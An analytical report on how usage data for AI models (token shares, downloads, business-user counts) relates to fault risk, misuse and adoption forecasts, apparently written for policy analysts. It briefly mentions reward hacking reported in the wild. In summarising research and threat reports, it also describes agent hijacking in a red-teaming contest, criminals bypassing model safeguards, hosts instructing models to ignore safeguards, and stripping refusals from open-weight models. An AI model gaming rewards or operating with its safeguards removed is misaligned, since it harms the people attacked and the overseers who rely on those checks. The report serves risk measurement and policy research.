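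The total harm may still be very different. If one clinic's booking system fails, patients can go to another clinic, but not if every clinic's system fails at once. Simultaneous failures therefore raise h, and usage figures can help show where they might occur. In the week to November 22, a single version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 31 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. OpenRouter can switch customers to another provider during an outage, but this doesn't help when the fault is in the model, because the new provider runs the same one.

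The number of separate services using a model would be a better measure of dependence on it than tokens, because a single customer may account for much of its traffic. For open-weight models, the number of derivatives offers some evidence. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports more than 113,000 models built on Qwen, 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek. A weakness in Qwen could carry over to many of its derivatives, though further training might remove it from some, and many derivatives have no users.

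Using several models reduces the danger less than the example suggests, because different models can share a weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some types of attack worked on many models, and attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones. If a company keeps a cheaper, less secure model as a backup, the same attack may work on both its main model and the backup.

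### Reach as a legal trigger

Some laws impose extra duties on a service once enough people use it. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reach plays a smaller role in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A model can qualify because of its capabilities, which the Act presumes to be high above a certain amount of training computation. The European Commission can also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its reach.

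Two of these criteria concern users. Criterion (f) is whether a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have that impact if it is "made available" to at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the text from July 2026, has both criteria in this form.

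Passing 10,000 business users meets one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, but doesn't automatically lead to that designation. The other criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and autonomy. Recital 111 of the Act ties systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, so reach adds to the case for regulating a capable model and would be a weak reason to designate a popular but simple one.

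The annex doesn't specify with whom a business user must be registered, so it's unclear whether customers who reach a model through a routing platform count. If only accounts with the developer count, a company that sells all its access through OpenRouter could have a large European business and no registered users. An open-weight model could also have no registered users, even if thousands of companies run it on their own servers.

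The opposite reading counts every business that could use a model through a platform. If a platform has 10,000 European business accounts, the several hundred models it lists would all pass the threshold on the same day, including some that nobody uses. Counting only businesses that have sent a model a request seems closer to the purpose of measuring reach, but the text does not clearly require any use.

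OpenRouter could use its accounts and billing addresses to count the businesses using a model. The Commission would still need to avoid double-counting companies that also have an account with the developer or on another platform. Public token totals would not help, because 10,000 businesses could generate fewer tokens than one company that runs agents heavily. A bakery and a bank count equally toward the threshold, so it is a better measure of how widely a model is used than of how much harm a fault could do.

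### Incident rates

AI incident databases list harms without the amount of use that produced them, which is the opposite of the problem with usage rankings. If one model has fifty reports and another has five, the first may be more dangerous, or people may just use it ten times as much. Dividing each model's reports by the number of tasks it was used for would separate these explanations, as long as the reports and task counts covered the same use.

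They usually don't. Let q be the probability that an incident enters the database and c the fraction of the model's tasks that the usage source records. Then

recorded rate = (N × r × q) / (N × c) = r × q / c.

Two models with the same true fault rate will have different recorded rates if either q or c differs. The comparison with Menlo's survey suggested that OpenRouter's coverage of open-weight use was at least 12 times its coverage of closed use in late 2026. If OpenRouter's counts were the denominator, a closed model would appear to have at least 12 times the incident rate of an equally faulty open-weight one.

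Reporting is just as uneven. The published entries in Reward Hacking in the Wild come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, where programmers are far more likely to post than nurses or teachers. Faults in famous models attract more attention, and successful cheating may go unnoticed. Some databases also include events that caused no harm. *Chinese Scientists Develop Autonomous Drone Swarm Capable of Human Tracking* (2022), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, describes possible misuse and states that no harm had occurred. Anyone calculating a rate of harm would have to leave such entries out.

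A risk can appear to rise or fall depending on the unit used to measure use. In the year to early December 2026, OpenRouter's requests grew about sevenfold and its tokens about 38-fold. If incident reports had also grown sevenfold, the rate per request would have stayed the same while the rate per token fell by 82 percent. A developer could honestly cite the lower rate per token as an improvement in safety, even though the rate would have fallen only because its agents were rereading more text.

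Checking a random sample of tasks would avoid most of the reporting bias, but OpenRouter keeps the text only for customers who agree to it, and those customers may not be typical. Random checks also require large samples to measure rare incidents. If reviewers found no incidents in 10,000 tasks, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000. To show that it was below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 tasks without an incident.

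Drug regulators often face the same difficulty. They receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug, so they compare the mix of reports instead. If deleted files make up 30 percent of the reports about one model and 10 percent of those about another, the first model may have a particular problem with deletions, even if nobody knows how much people use either. The comparison works if users are about equally likely to report each kind of fault in a given model, or if the differences in reporting between kinds of fault are the same for both models. It can't show which model is safer overall, because a model with three times as many faults of every kind as another would have the same mix of reports.

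## Misuse by small numbers of people

Faults in ordinary use increase with the number of tasks, but a few people can cause deliberate harm with very little traffic. A campaign of break-ins that used a billion tokens would account for 0.0004 percent of the roughly 250 trillion that OpenRouter handled in the last full week of November 2026. Raising one model's share by a tenth of a percentage point would take 250 such campaigns on that model in the same week.

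A billion tokens is a realistic amount for a small group to use in a cyberattack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a limit of 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts, so the attempts used at most a billion in total. At OpenRouter's average price for agentic traffic in November, a billion tokens would cost about $120.

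### What deliberate harm depends on

Suppose M malicious groups try to use a model for attacks. Let g be the fraction that get the help they want despite the model's safeguards, x the fraction of those that someone detects and cuts off in time, and u the amount by which the model's help raises a group's chance of success. Then

extra successful attacks = M × g × (1 − x) × u.

Suppose 1,000 groups planning attacks try to use a popular closed model. Its safeguards let 20 percent of them through, its developer cuts off half of those in time, and the model raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points for the remaining 100. That adds five successful attacks on average. An obscure open-weight model that only 100 such groups try would also add five if it gave the same help, never refused, and ran on private machines where nobody could cut it off. The closed model may have a thousand times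 as many ordinary customers, but they affect the result only if a larger customer base also means that more groups try to misuse the model.

The value of u depends on what else the group could use. A fraudster who wants a convincing email gains little from a better model because many models can write one. A group that wants to break into a well-defended network may gain a lot from the best model and almost nothing from the tenth best. Evaluators call this added ability "uplift". NIST is taking public comments on draft guidance for measuring it until February 22, 2027.

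### Models in the threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which involved very few people. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

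These people used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and it involved copying a model's abilities rather than attacking anyone. The company says safeguards greatly reduce what those models will do in a cyberattack. If that explains the pattern, attackers chose models partly by what the safeguards allowed. But attackers also had less time to use the newest models, since Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Anthropic may have missed some cases.

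Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and cautions that they aren't typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how often attackers choose each model. A larger sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, or roughly 65 a month. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. This sample also covers only Claude.

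Google's reports are broader because its Mandiant unit also investigates break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that criminals and state-backed groups were still using commercially available models. One China-linked group used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. In February 2026, Google described Xanthorox, a service that was sold to criminals as an independent model but relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

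Attackers use open-weight models too. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), malware from the Russia-linked group APT28 sent requests to open models on Hugging Face. In 2026, Google's analysts discovered a server running an attack system connected to several frontier models and several local ones (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The system could produce and launch attacks without human involvement. When an attacker switches between models like this, the attack may not be attributable to any single model.

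### Detection bias

Anthropic can examine traffic to Claude and Google can examine traffic to Gemini, but neither can examine what a criminal does with a private copy of Qwen. Counts of reported cases are therefore skewed in the same way as usage data that covers some models better than others. Suppose 100 groups misuse a closed model and 100 misuse private copies of an open-weight one. If the closed model's developer catches 30 groups and outside investigators trace one attack to the open-weight model, the closed model appears to have 30 times as much misuse.

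A developer that improves its detection will report more cases even if misuse hasn't changed, and one that never looks for misuse will have no cases to report.

Investigators often can't tell which AI model an attacker used. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an exploit that criminals had planned to use on a large scale against a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI, partly because the code was written like a textbook and included an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini, but it didn't name another.

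The server Markovic describes was found because its operator had left it exposed. Google also said that current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to detect. More careful attackers are probably underrepresented in reports like these, and they may prefer different models.

Misuse can also look like someone else's ordinary traffic. The activist in Anthropic's report worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. If the owners had been OpenRouter customers, the platform would have counted the attack as their normal use. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that pooling accounts, through programs that combine many keys behind a single connection, also makes individual users harder to distinguish. Its examples are programs that people run themselves and do not include OpenRouter.

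Even attackers may be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model.

### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American agencies UK AISI and CAISI published results from a test of 41 tasks that involved developing software exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in this area. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

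The attack on the simulated company network required 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached an average of 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had done so in six and seven out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval for one success in ten extends from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

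The agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, not how much help a malicious customer would get. In the formula, Kimi K3 probably had a lower u than the best American models but a higher g, and the evaluation doesn't establish which difference matters more.

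UK AISI and CAISI report that they could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They also note that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had deliberately built in a way through. One success shows that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it initial access, but it is not evidence that the model could do the same to a bank.

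Kimi K3's usage share would have added almost nothing to these findings. The model was a week old, so its share would mostly have reflected early curiosity. A usage ranking might have helped the agencies choose which model to test, but if they had waited for a model to become popular, they would have tested it after its weights were public.

Information about where people run Kimi K3 would have been more useful, because a token share doesn't show whether a few hosts or thousands of organisations run the model. If three hosts handled nearly all of its traffic, they could screen requests and close accounts, and officials would know whom to contact. No small group of hosts could control access this way if 3,000 organisations ran their own copies.

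TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A later fall in Kimi K3's token share would be weak evidence of falling risk, because anyone with a copy could still use it.

The July results also went out of date quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the model's share in September was zero. In December, UK AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on such tasks, and had warned, as quoted by Import AI (2026), that defenders "have a short window to prepare".

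### Privately hosted models on the open internet

Researchers can count some privately hosted models because the owners have left them reachable from the internet. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, accepts connections only from that computer by default, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study conducted with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

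That total is much larger than the number of hosts available at any one time. The scans found 36 percent of the hosts only once, while the 13 percent that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations. SentinelLABS puts the persistent core at about 23,000 hosts. In an earlier scan, reported in *Ollama Drama*, Censys found 10,600 exposed installations and sent each one two harmless questions. About 1,500, or 14 percent, answered at least one.

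Nearly half of the 175,108 hosts advertised that their models could use tools, so an outsider might be able to get those models to take actions as well as write text. At least 201 hosts, or 0.1 percent, used a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that hosts disclosed. An owner could also run a model whose refusals someone had already removed, which would need no such instruction.

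The scans recorded which models were installed on exposed hosts but not the prompts sent to them, so they don't measure misuse. A stranger could use an exposed host to write spam at the owner's expense, and neither the model's developer nor a routing platform would have any record of it. The scans also miss everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, including any criminals who took basic precautions.

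### Models with weakened refusals

An open-weight model's refusals can be weakened by further training or by editing its weights. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face for models that lacked safeguards. Installing and questioning every model would have taken too long, so they started with 1,218 known examples and followed the links between models and the data used to train them. They classified 11,598 of 17,104 models as lacking safeguards. They then tested a random sample of 84 of the 11,598, and all of them lacked safeguards, which suggests that fewer than about 4 percent of the 11,598 were misclassified.

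Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each. The most downloaded, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that the French company Mistral released with no safeguards to remove. Researchers and companies have many legitimate reasons to download it. Even for the other models, download counts don't show how many people use them, let alone how many do so maliciously.

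Lin and colleagues also looked for products built on such models. They found 52 among 188 AI applications listed in web directories, another 229 on GitHub, and 32 listings on three underground forums. Many offered uncensored chat or erotic role-play, and some offered help with hacking. One web application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, a better measure of reach than any download count in the study.

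*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a newer and larger survey, counted repositories rather than downloads. It searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and found 3,471 originals with weakened refusals and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. People other than the original publishers made most of the copies, so deleting an original leaves its copies available.

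10a Labs also identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend these models, and classified 411 (25 percent) as explicitly malicious. The others could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or an average of roughly seven each. Many probably have few users, although people who download a hacking tool may not want to star it publicly.

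### Popularity as an indirect predictor

Popularity may still predict misuse indirectly. A widely used model attracts more guides, software and altered versions, which make it easier to misuse. Attackers also need help with much the same things as other people. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers, like ordinary users, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting. If attackers choose models the way other customers do, M should rise with market share.

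Altered models offer some support for this. 10a Labs concluded that people modify Qwen mainly because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese. Chinese models' share of new repositories with weakened refusals rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, as their downloads also grew quickly.

We can compare the survey's figures with the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked and the OpenRouter data they obtained. The first column of figures gives shares of all downloads of American, Chinese and European models in their data. The second is calculated from the shares 10a Labs reports for each region and family.

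| Model family | Downloads to March 2026 | Repositories with weakened refusals, January 2024 to March 2026 | Open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46% | About 30% | At most 14.4% |
| Llama | 23% | About 30% | 0% by August 2025 |
| Mistral | At most 8% | About 9% | Not given |
| DeepSeek | At most 10% | Under 8% | 31.1% |

The two model families with the most downloads also have the most altered versions. Token share is a much worse guide to which models people alter. DeepSeek had the largest token share in January but few altered versions, while Llama had about 30 percent of the altered repositories even after it had dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used open-weight models. Part of Llama's total dates from 2024, when it was more popular. Model size probably matters too, since 41 percent of the altered models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters,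 far fewer than the DeepSeek models that lead on OpenRouter.

The most common model families on the exposed hosts SentinelLABS studied were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order. This order is closer to the ranking by downloads than to the ranking by tokens, so downloads seem to be the better indicator for privately run models.

Convenience may explain some of the apparent effect of popularity. Thirty percent of the GitHub applications use Dolphin, a family of altered models, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's standard library, where a single command installs it. A program released in late 2025 automated the removal of refusals, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But the growth in applications had begun months earlier, as Ollama's library matured. Easy installation apparently mattered more than the number of altered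 models available, though people tend to package popular models first.

Popularity could also reduce misuse. A developer with a large income can pay for a bigger security team, and more outside researchers will report weaknesses in a model they use every day. This applies mainly to closed models, whose developers can change the safeguards after release.

A proper test would estimate β in

misuse = k × popularity^β,

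where k depends on the model's capability, size, safeguards and ease of installation. If β is 1, doubling a model's popularity doubles its misuse, and if β is 0, popularity has no effect. The figures in the table can't settle the question even for altered versions. Qwen has twice Llama's downloads and about the same number of altered repositories, which implies a β near 0. Llama has about three times as many downloads as Mistral and three and a half times as many altered repositories, which implies a β of about 1.

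Researchers could start with existing data. Lambert and Brand track downloads and derivatives, and the 10a Labs survey has a publication date for each repository. Combining the two by month would show whether a model's downloads rise before or after the number of altered versions does. Hugging Face could improve on this by publishing download counts for altered models with repeat requests removed. The cleanest comparison would be between two models of similar size and ability, only one of which Ollama had added to its standard library.

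Altered versions and malicious applications are only steps towards an attack. Testing their link to actual harm would require a sample of attacks in which investigators were equally likely to identify any model, open or closed. Developers' own threat reports can't provide such a sample. Servers that police seize or researchers find exposed are better sources, because their files may list every model the attacker used. Malware that contains the name of the model it contacts would also be a better source than developers' reports.

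Markovic reports Google's finding that exploits of previously unknown flaws rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026, but these counts don't show whether the attackers used AI or which models they used. To link attacks to models, researchers would also need a rule for attackers who use several at once. If they attributed each attack to every model the attacker had installed, they would overcount popular models that were installed but never used. The best evidence would therefore be the attacker's request logs.

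## Forecasting adoption from benchmarks and past use

If attackers tend to choose popular models, a safety agency would need to forecast which models will become popular so that it can test them beforehand. Analysts can make this forecast in two ways. The benchmark method combines a model's test scores into an estimate of its capability, then uses that estimate and the model's price to predict how much use it will attract. The usage method extrapolates from past shares of use or growth rates, without an estimate of capability.

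With the benchmark method, analysts can update a forecast on the day a new model is released, but only if they know how much customers care about test scores. The usage method reflects everything that has influenced customers so far, including things nobody measured, but it can't account for a model that doesn't exist yet.

### A choice model with two models

To turn scores into shares, economists often use a logit choice model, a simpler version of the one Lisk fitted to OpenRouter's data. Each model has an appeal

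V = βq − α ln p + ξ,

where q is its capability score, p is its price, β and α are the weights customers give to capability and price, and ξ stands for everything else that attracts them, such as brand or speed. A model's share of use is e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all models. With only two models, A and B, and no difference in ξ, this becomes

share of A / share of B = e^(β(q_A − q_B)) × (p_B / p_A)^α.

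For a model with a small share, α is approximately the price elasticity.

Suppose A scores 200 points higher than B and costs $2 per million tokens, while B costs $0.40. Suppose also that a 200-point lead doubles A's use relative to B's, and that α is 1, so A's five-times-higher price cuts its relative use to a fifth. The ratio of A's use to B's is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so A has 29 percent of use and B has 71 percent. If A's developer replaces it with a model that scores another 200 points higher at the same price, the ratio doubles to 0.8 and B's share falls to 56 percent.

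The usage method needs only B's past shares. If B rose from 62 to 71 percent over the last quarter, adding another 9 points gives a forecast of 80 percent. An analyst who knew that the new version of A was coming would then have two forecasts for B, 56 and 80 percent. To choose sensibly between them, the analyst would need to know how well each method had worked before.

The weights are difficult to estimate because the same token shares can fit customers who care a great deal about capability and customers who hardly care about it. Tunguz (2026), in *Model Release Exhaustion*, reports that 84 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in August went to models below the state of the art. The six models that handled most of those tokens performed about 77 percent as well as the best model and cost 2.5 percent as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. As a rough calculation, we can treat the cheaper models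 as one model and the best ones as another. The cheaper group then had about 5.25 times as many tokens at one-fortieth of the price. If α is 1, price alone would have given it 40 times as many tokens, so the better models' quality must have raised their relative use 7.6-fold. If α is 0.5, price alone would have given it 6.3 times as many, so quality raised the better models' relative use only 1.2-fold.

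A choice model based only on scores and prices can also rank AI models in the wrong order, whatever weights it uses. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 percent on a programming benchmark and cost $1.25 per million tokens, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, scored 60.4 percent and cost $3. Such a choice model must rank Gemini above Claude, but Fradkin found that customers used Claude more, even in the two largest coding apps. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Gemini had been out for only a few weeks and its first version limited how many requests customers could send. Fradkin suggests that customers may have preferred Claude for its brand, its integration with coding tools or qualities that benchmarks don't measure. An analyst can include all of this in ξ, but only after seeing how much people use the model, so ξ is little help in forecasting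 use of a new one.

### CAISI's eight-month lag

The benchmark method also needs a single capability score for each model. CAISI calculates one with an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

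p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates every model's ability (θ) and every task's difficulty (δ) together, based on which models solved which tasks. It gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model that scores 200 points higher solves it three-quarters of the time.

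In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

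That number depends on the choice of tests. Every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90 percent on all three mathematics benchmarks, so those benchmarks hardly distinguish between them. But on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and some of the tests were not public.

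Other estimates of the gap are shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models at about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months. Both figures compare open-weight and closed models regardless of country, so they don't directly contradict CAISI's comparison of China and the United States.

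Mozilla also found that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. For open-weight models, task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Forecasting adoption a year ahead from benchmarks therefore means extrapolating a past trend, as the usage method does, but in capability instead of use.

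### Growth in use without a smaller gap

Open-weight models went from 31 to 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between December 2025 and late November 2026. There is little sign that they did so by closing the capability gap. CAISI found that the American lead over China tended to stay at roughly eight months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares models by their scores on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026. At scores of around 1,500, a 3.3 percent lead is about 48 points, enough for voters to prefer the closed model in roughly 57 percent of comparisons. A forecast based only on this gap would have predicted that open-weight models would lose share.

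Customers may care more about whether a model is good enough for their work than about how far it trails the best one. Suppose a large class of agentic work requires a capability score of 700. Over a year, the best open-weight model improves from 600 to 800 points and the best closed model from 1,060 to 1,260. The gap is still 460 points, but customers can now move all of that work to the cheaper open-weight model. A choice model that uses only the difference in scores would predict no change.

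This explanation fits OpenRouter's account that open-weight models gained share once they performed well enough for agents. Mozilla similarly concludes that either kind of model can handle tasks that take less than eight hours. Demirer and colleagues found in 2025 that the required capability varied by use. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while customers used much less capable ones for roleplay and translation. A better benchmark forecast would therefore estimate the minimum capability for each kind of work. But in late 2025, an analyst would have had to guess both the capability agents needed and when cheap models would reach it.

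The price in the choice model needs similar care, because customers pay for finished work. At the prices CAISI lists, new input costs $1.74 per million tokens on V4 Pro and $0.75 on GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar capability score. V4 Pro charges less for cached input ($0.0145 against $0.075) and for output ($3.48 against $4.50). The 20-step file repair described earlier, with 532,000 of its 590,000 tokens cached, would cost about 13 cents on V4 Pro and 12 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. Comparing only the prices of new input would make V4 Pro look more than twice as expensive. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro's costs ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above, depending on the benchmark.

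### The Arena lead and the download lead

Lambert and Brand's data seem to support the benchmark method. China's best open-weight models passed the American ones on Arena in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Cumulative downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open-weight model tend to choose the best one. However, these dates alone don't show that adoption follows capability after about seven months.

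A single pair of dates can't establish this, because many other things happened in the months before July 2025 and any of them could have been the cause. The date when cumulative totals cross also depends on how far behind one side was at the start. At the beginning of March 2025, American models had 177 million downloads and Chinese models had 97 million, a difference of 80 million. By the end of July, Chinese models were 23 million ahead, so they had gained 103 million more downloads than American models in five months, or about 21 million more per month. Chinese models were probably ahead in new downloads for much of that time, although their total was still behind.

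If American models had started March with a lead of 160 million and the gap had closed at the same pace, the totals would have crossed about four months later. The apparent delay between capability and adoption would have been 11 months instead of seven, with no change in how people responded to the Arena scores.

The two crossings also involved different companies. DeepSeek produced the model that took the lead on Arena, but Qwen models, including many small ones that would not top a performance ranking, account for most downloads of Chinese models. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise as a basis for derivative models to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, three months before China took the lead on Arena. By this measure, adoption began to shift first.

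A stronger test would compare models of similar size, month by month, and check whether new downloads rose after benchmark scores rose. Lambert and Brand track enough models for researchers to estimate the relation from some model families and test it on others.

### Extending past shares

The usage method did no better at predicting OpenRouter's shift to open-weight models. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues described an "equilibrium" with these models at roughly 30 percent of tokens. A forecast that the open-weight share would stay at that month's 31 percent would have been 47 percentage points too low a year later. Extending the decline that Demirer and colleagues had found since August would have given an even worse forecast.

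A forecast based on a longer trend would have correctly predicted a rise but underestimated it. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, open-weight models averaged about 27 percent of weekly tokens over the year and ended it at about a third. If their share rose steadily, it started near 20 percent and gained about 13 points. Forecasting another 13-point gain would have given 46 percent for late 2026, which is 32 points too low.

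Short forecasts may work better. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 11 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026, 29 percent in June and 36 percent in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), also using Vercel's data, reports 56 percent for August. These figures allow two forecasts, each one month ahead. The July forecast extends the average monthly gain from April to June, and the August forecast extends the gain from June to July.

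| Month | If the share had not changed | If the gain had continued | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| August 2026 | 36% | 43% | 56% |

In both months, extending the trend was more accurate than assuming no change, with an average error of 7.5 points instead of 13.5. But two months are very little evidence, and part of the August jump may come from a change in which models were counted. Vercel's July figure covers only four Chinese developers, while Vaughan-Nichols describes the August figure as covering models with downloadable weights.

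How well past use predicts the future also depends on what is being forecast. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July. Anthropic's share of spending was above 60 percent in every month that Vercel had measured, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that it rose from 61 percent in June to 65 percent in July. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 29 points for Google's share of tokens over three months and by 4 points for Anthropic's share of spending over one month.

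Extending growth in total volume is riskier still, because a share can't exceed 100 percent but volume has no such limit. In the week of November 9, OpenRouter processed 182 trillion tokens, 39 times as many as a year earlier, so volume had doubled about every ten weeks. Suppose it now doubles every 10.5 weeks. In a year it would grow by a factor of

2^(52/10.5) ≈ 31,

to about 5,600 trillion tokens a week. If the doubling time were 15 weeks instead, volume would grow only 11-fold.

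The 31-fold forecast looks less cautious when converted to spending. Customers spent roughly $32 million on OpenRouter in the week of November 9. If the forecast held and the average price stayed the same, they would be spending about $1 billion a week a year later, or $52 billion a year. That is more than half of the $100 billion a year that Menlo Ventures estimates businesses now spend on AI outside finished applications. For the forecast to hold without any growth in spending, the average price would have to fall by 97 percent, to about half a cent per million tokens. MiniMax currently charges about three times that for cached input alone on its inexpensive M3.1 Flash model.

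Growth in spending had already slowed by November. In the first week of December, token volume fell from 252 trillion to 235 trillion, whereas doubling every 10.5 weeks would have raised it to about 269 trillion. One week's drop is weak evidence, but for token volume to keep growing at the old rate, either prices must now fall a lot or customers must start increasing their budgets again.

### Turnover and retention

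Past shares are least useful for forecasting individual models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 did not exist when OpenRouter published its ranking for the week to September 6, but eleven weeks later it had 31 percent of the platform's tokens. Extending the September shares could not have predicted this, though a forecast for DeepSeek's models as a group might have captured some of the rise. The best model also holds its position for an average of only 41 days, according to *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026).

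*Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports from Vercel's data that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If every model lost share at a constant rate with that half-life, about 63 percent of tokens would be on models less than two months old and 5 percent on models more than six months old. But Vercel found that 19 percent of July's tokens were on models that had been on its gateway six months earlier, nearly four times the expected share. The two reports cover different months and may define age differently. Most models also probably fade quickly while a few last much longer, in which case a single half-life would underestimate use of the older ones.

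A new model's early growth can be just as misleading. Moonshot's Kimi K3 tripled its daily tokens on Vercel between its launch week and the last week of July, about two weeks later. Tripling every two weeks would mean 27-fold growth in six weeks. Fradkin studied three launches in early 2025 and found that use jumped at first and then stabilised within a few weeks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro continued to grow more slowly. These are only three launches on one platform, but they are a good reason to wait about a month before extrapolating a new model's growth. The forecast must still allow for a successor drawing traffic away, since most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's early traffic came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

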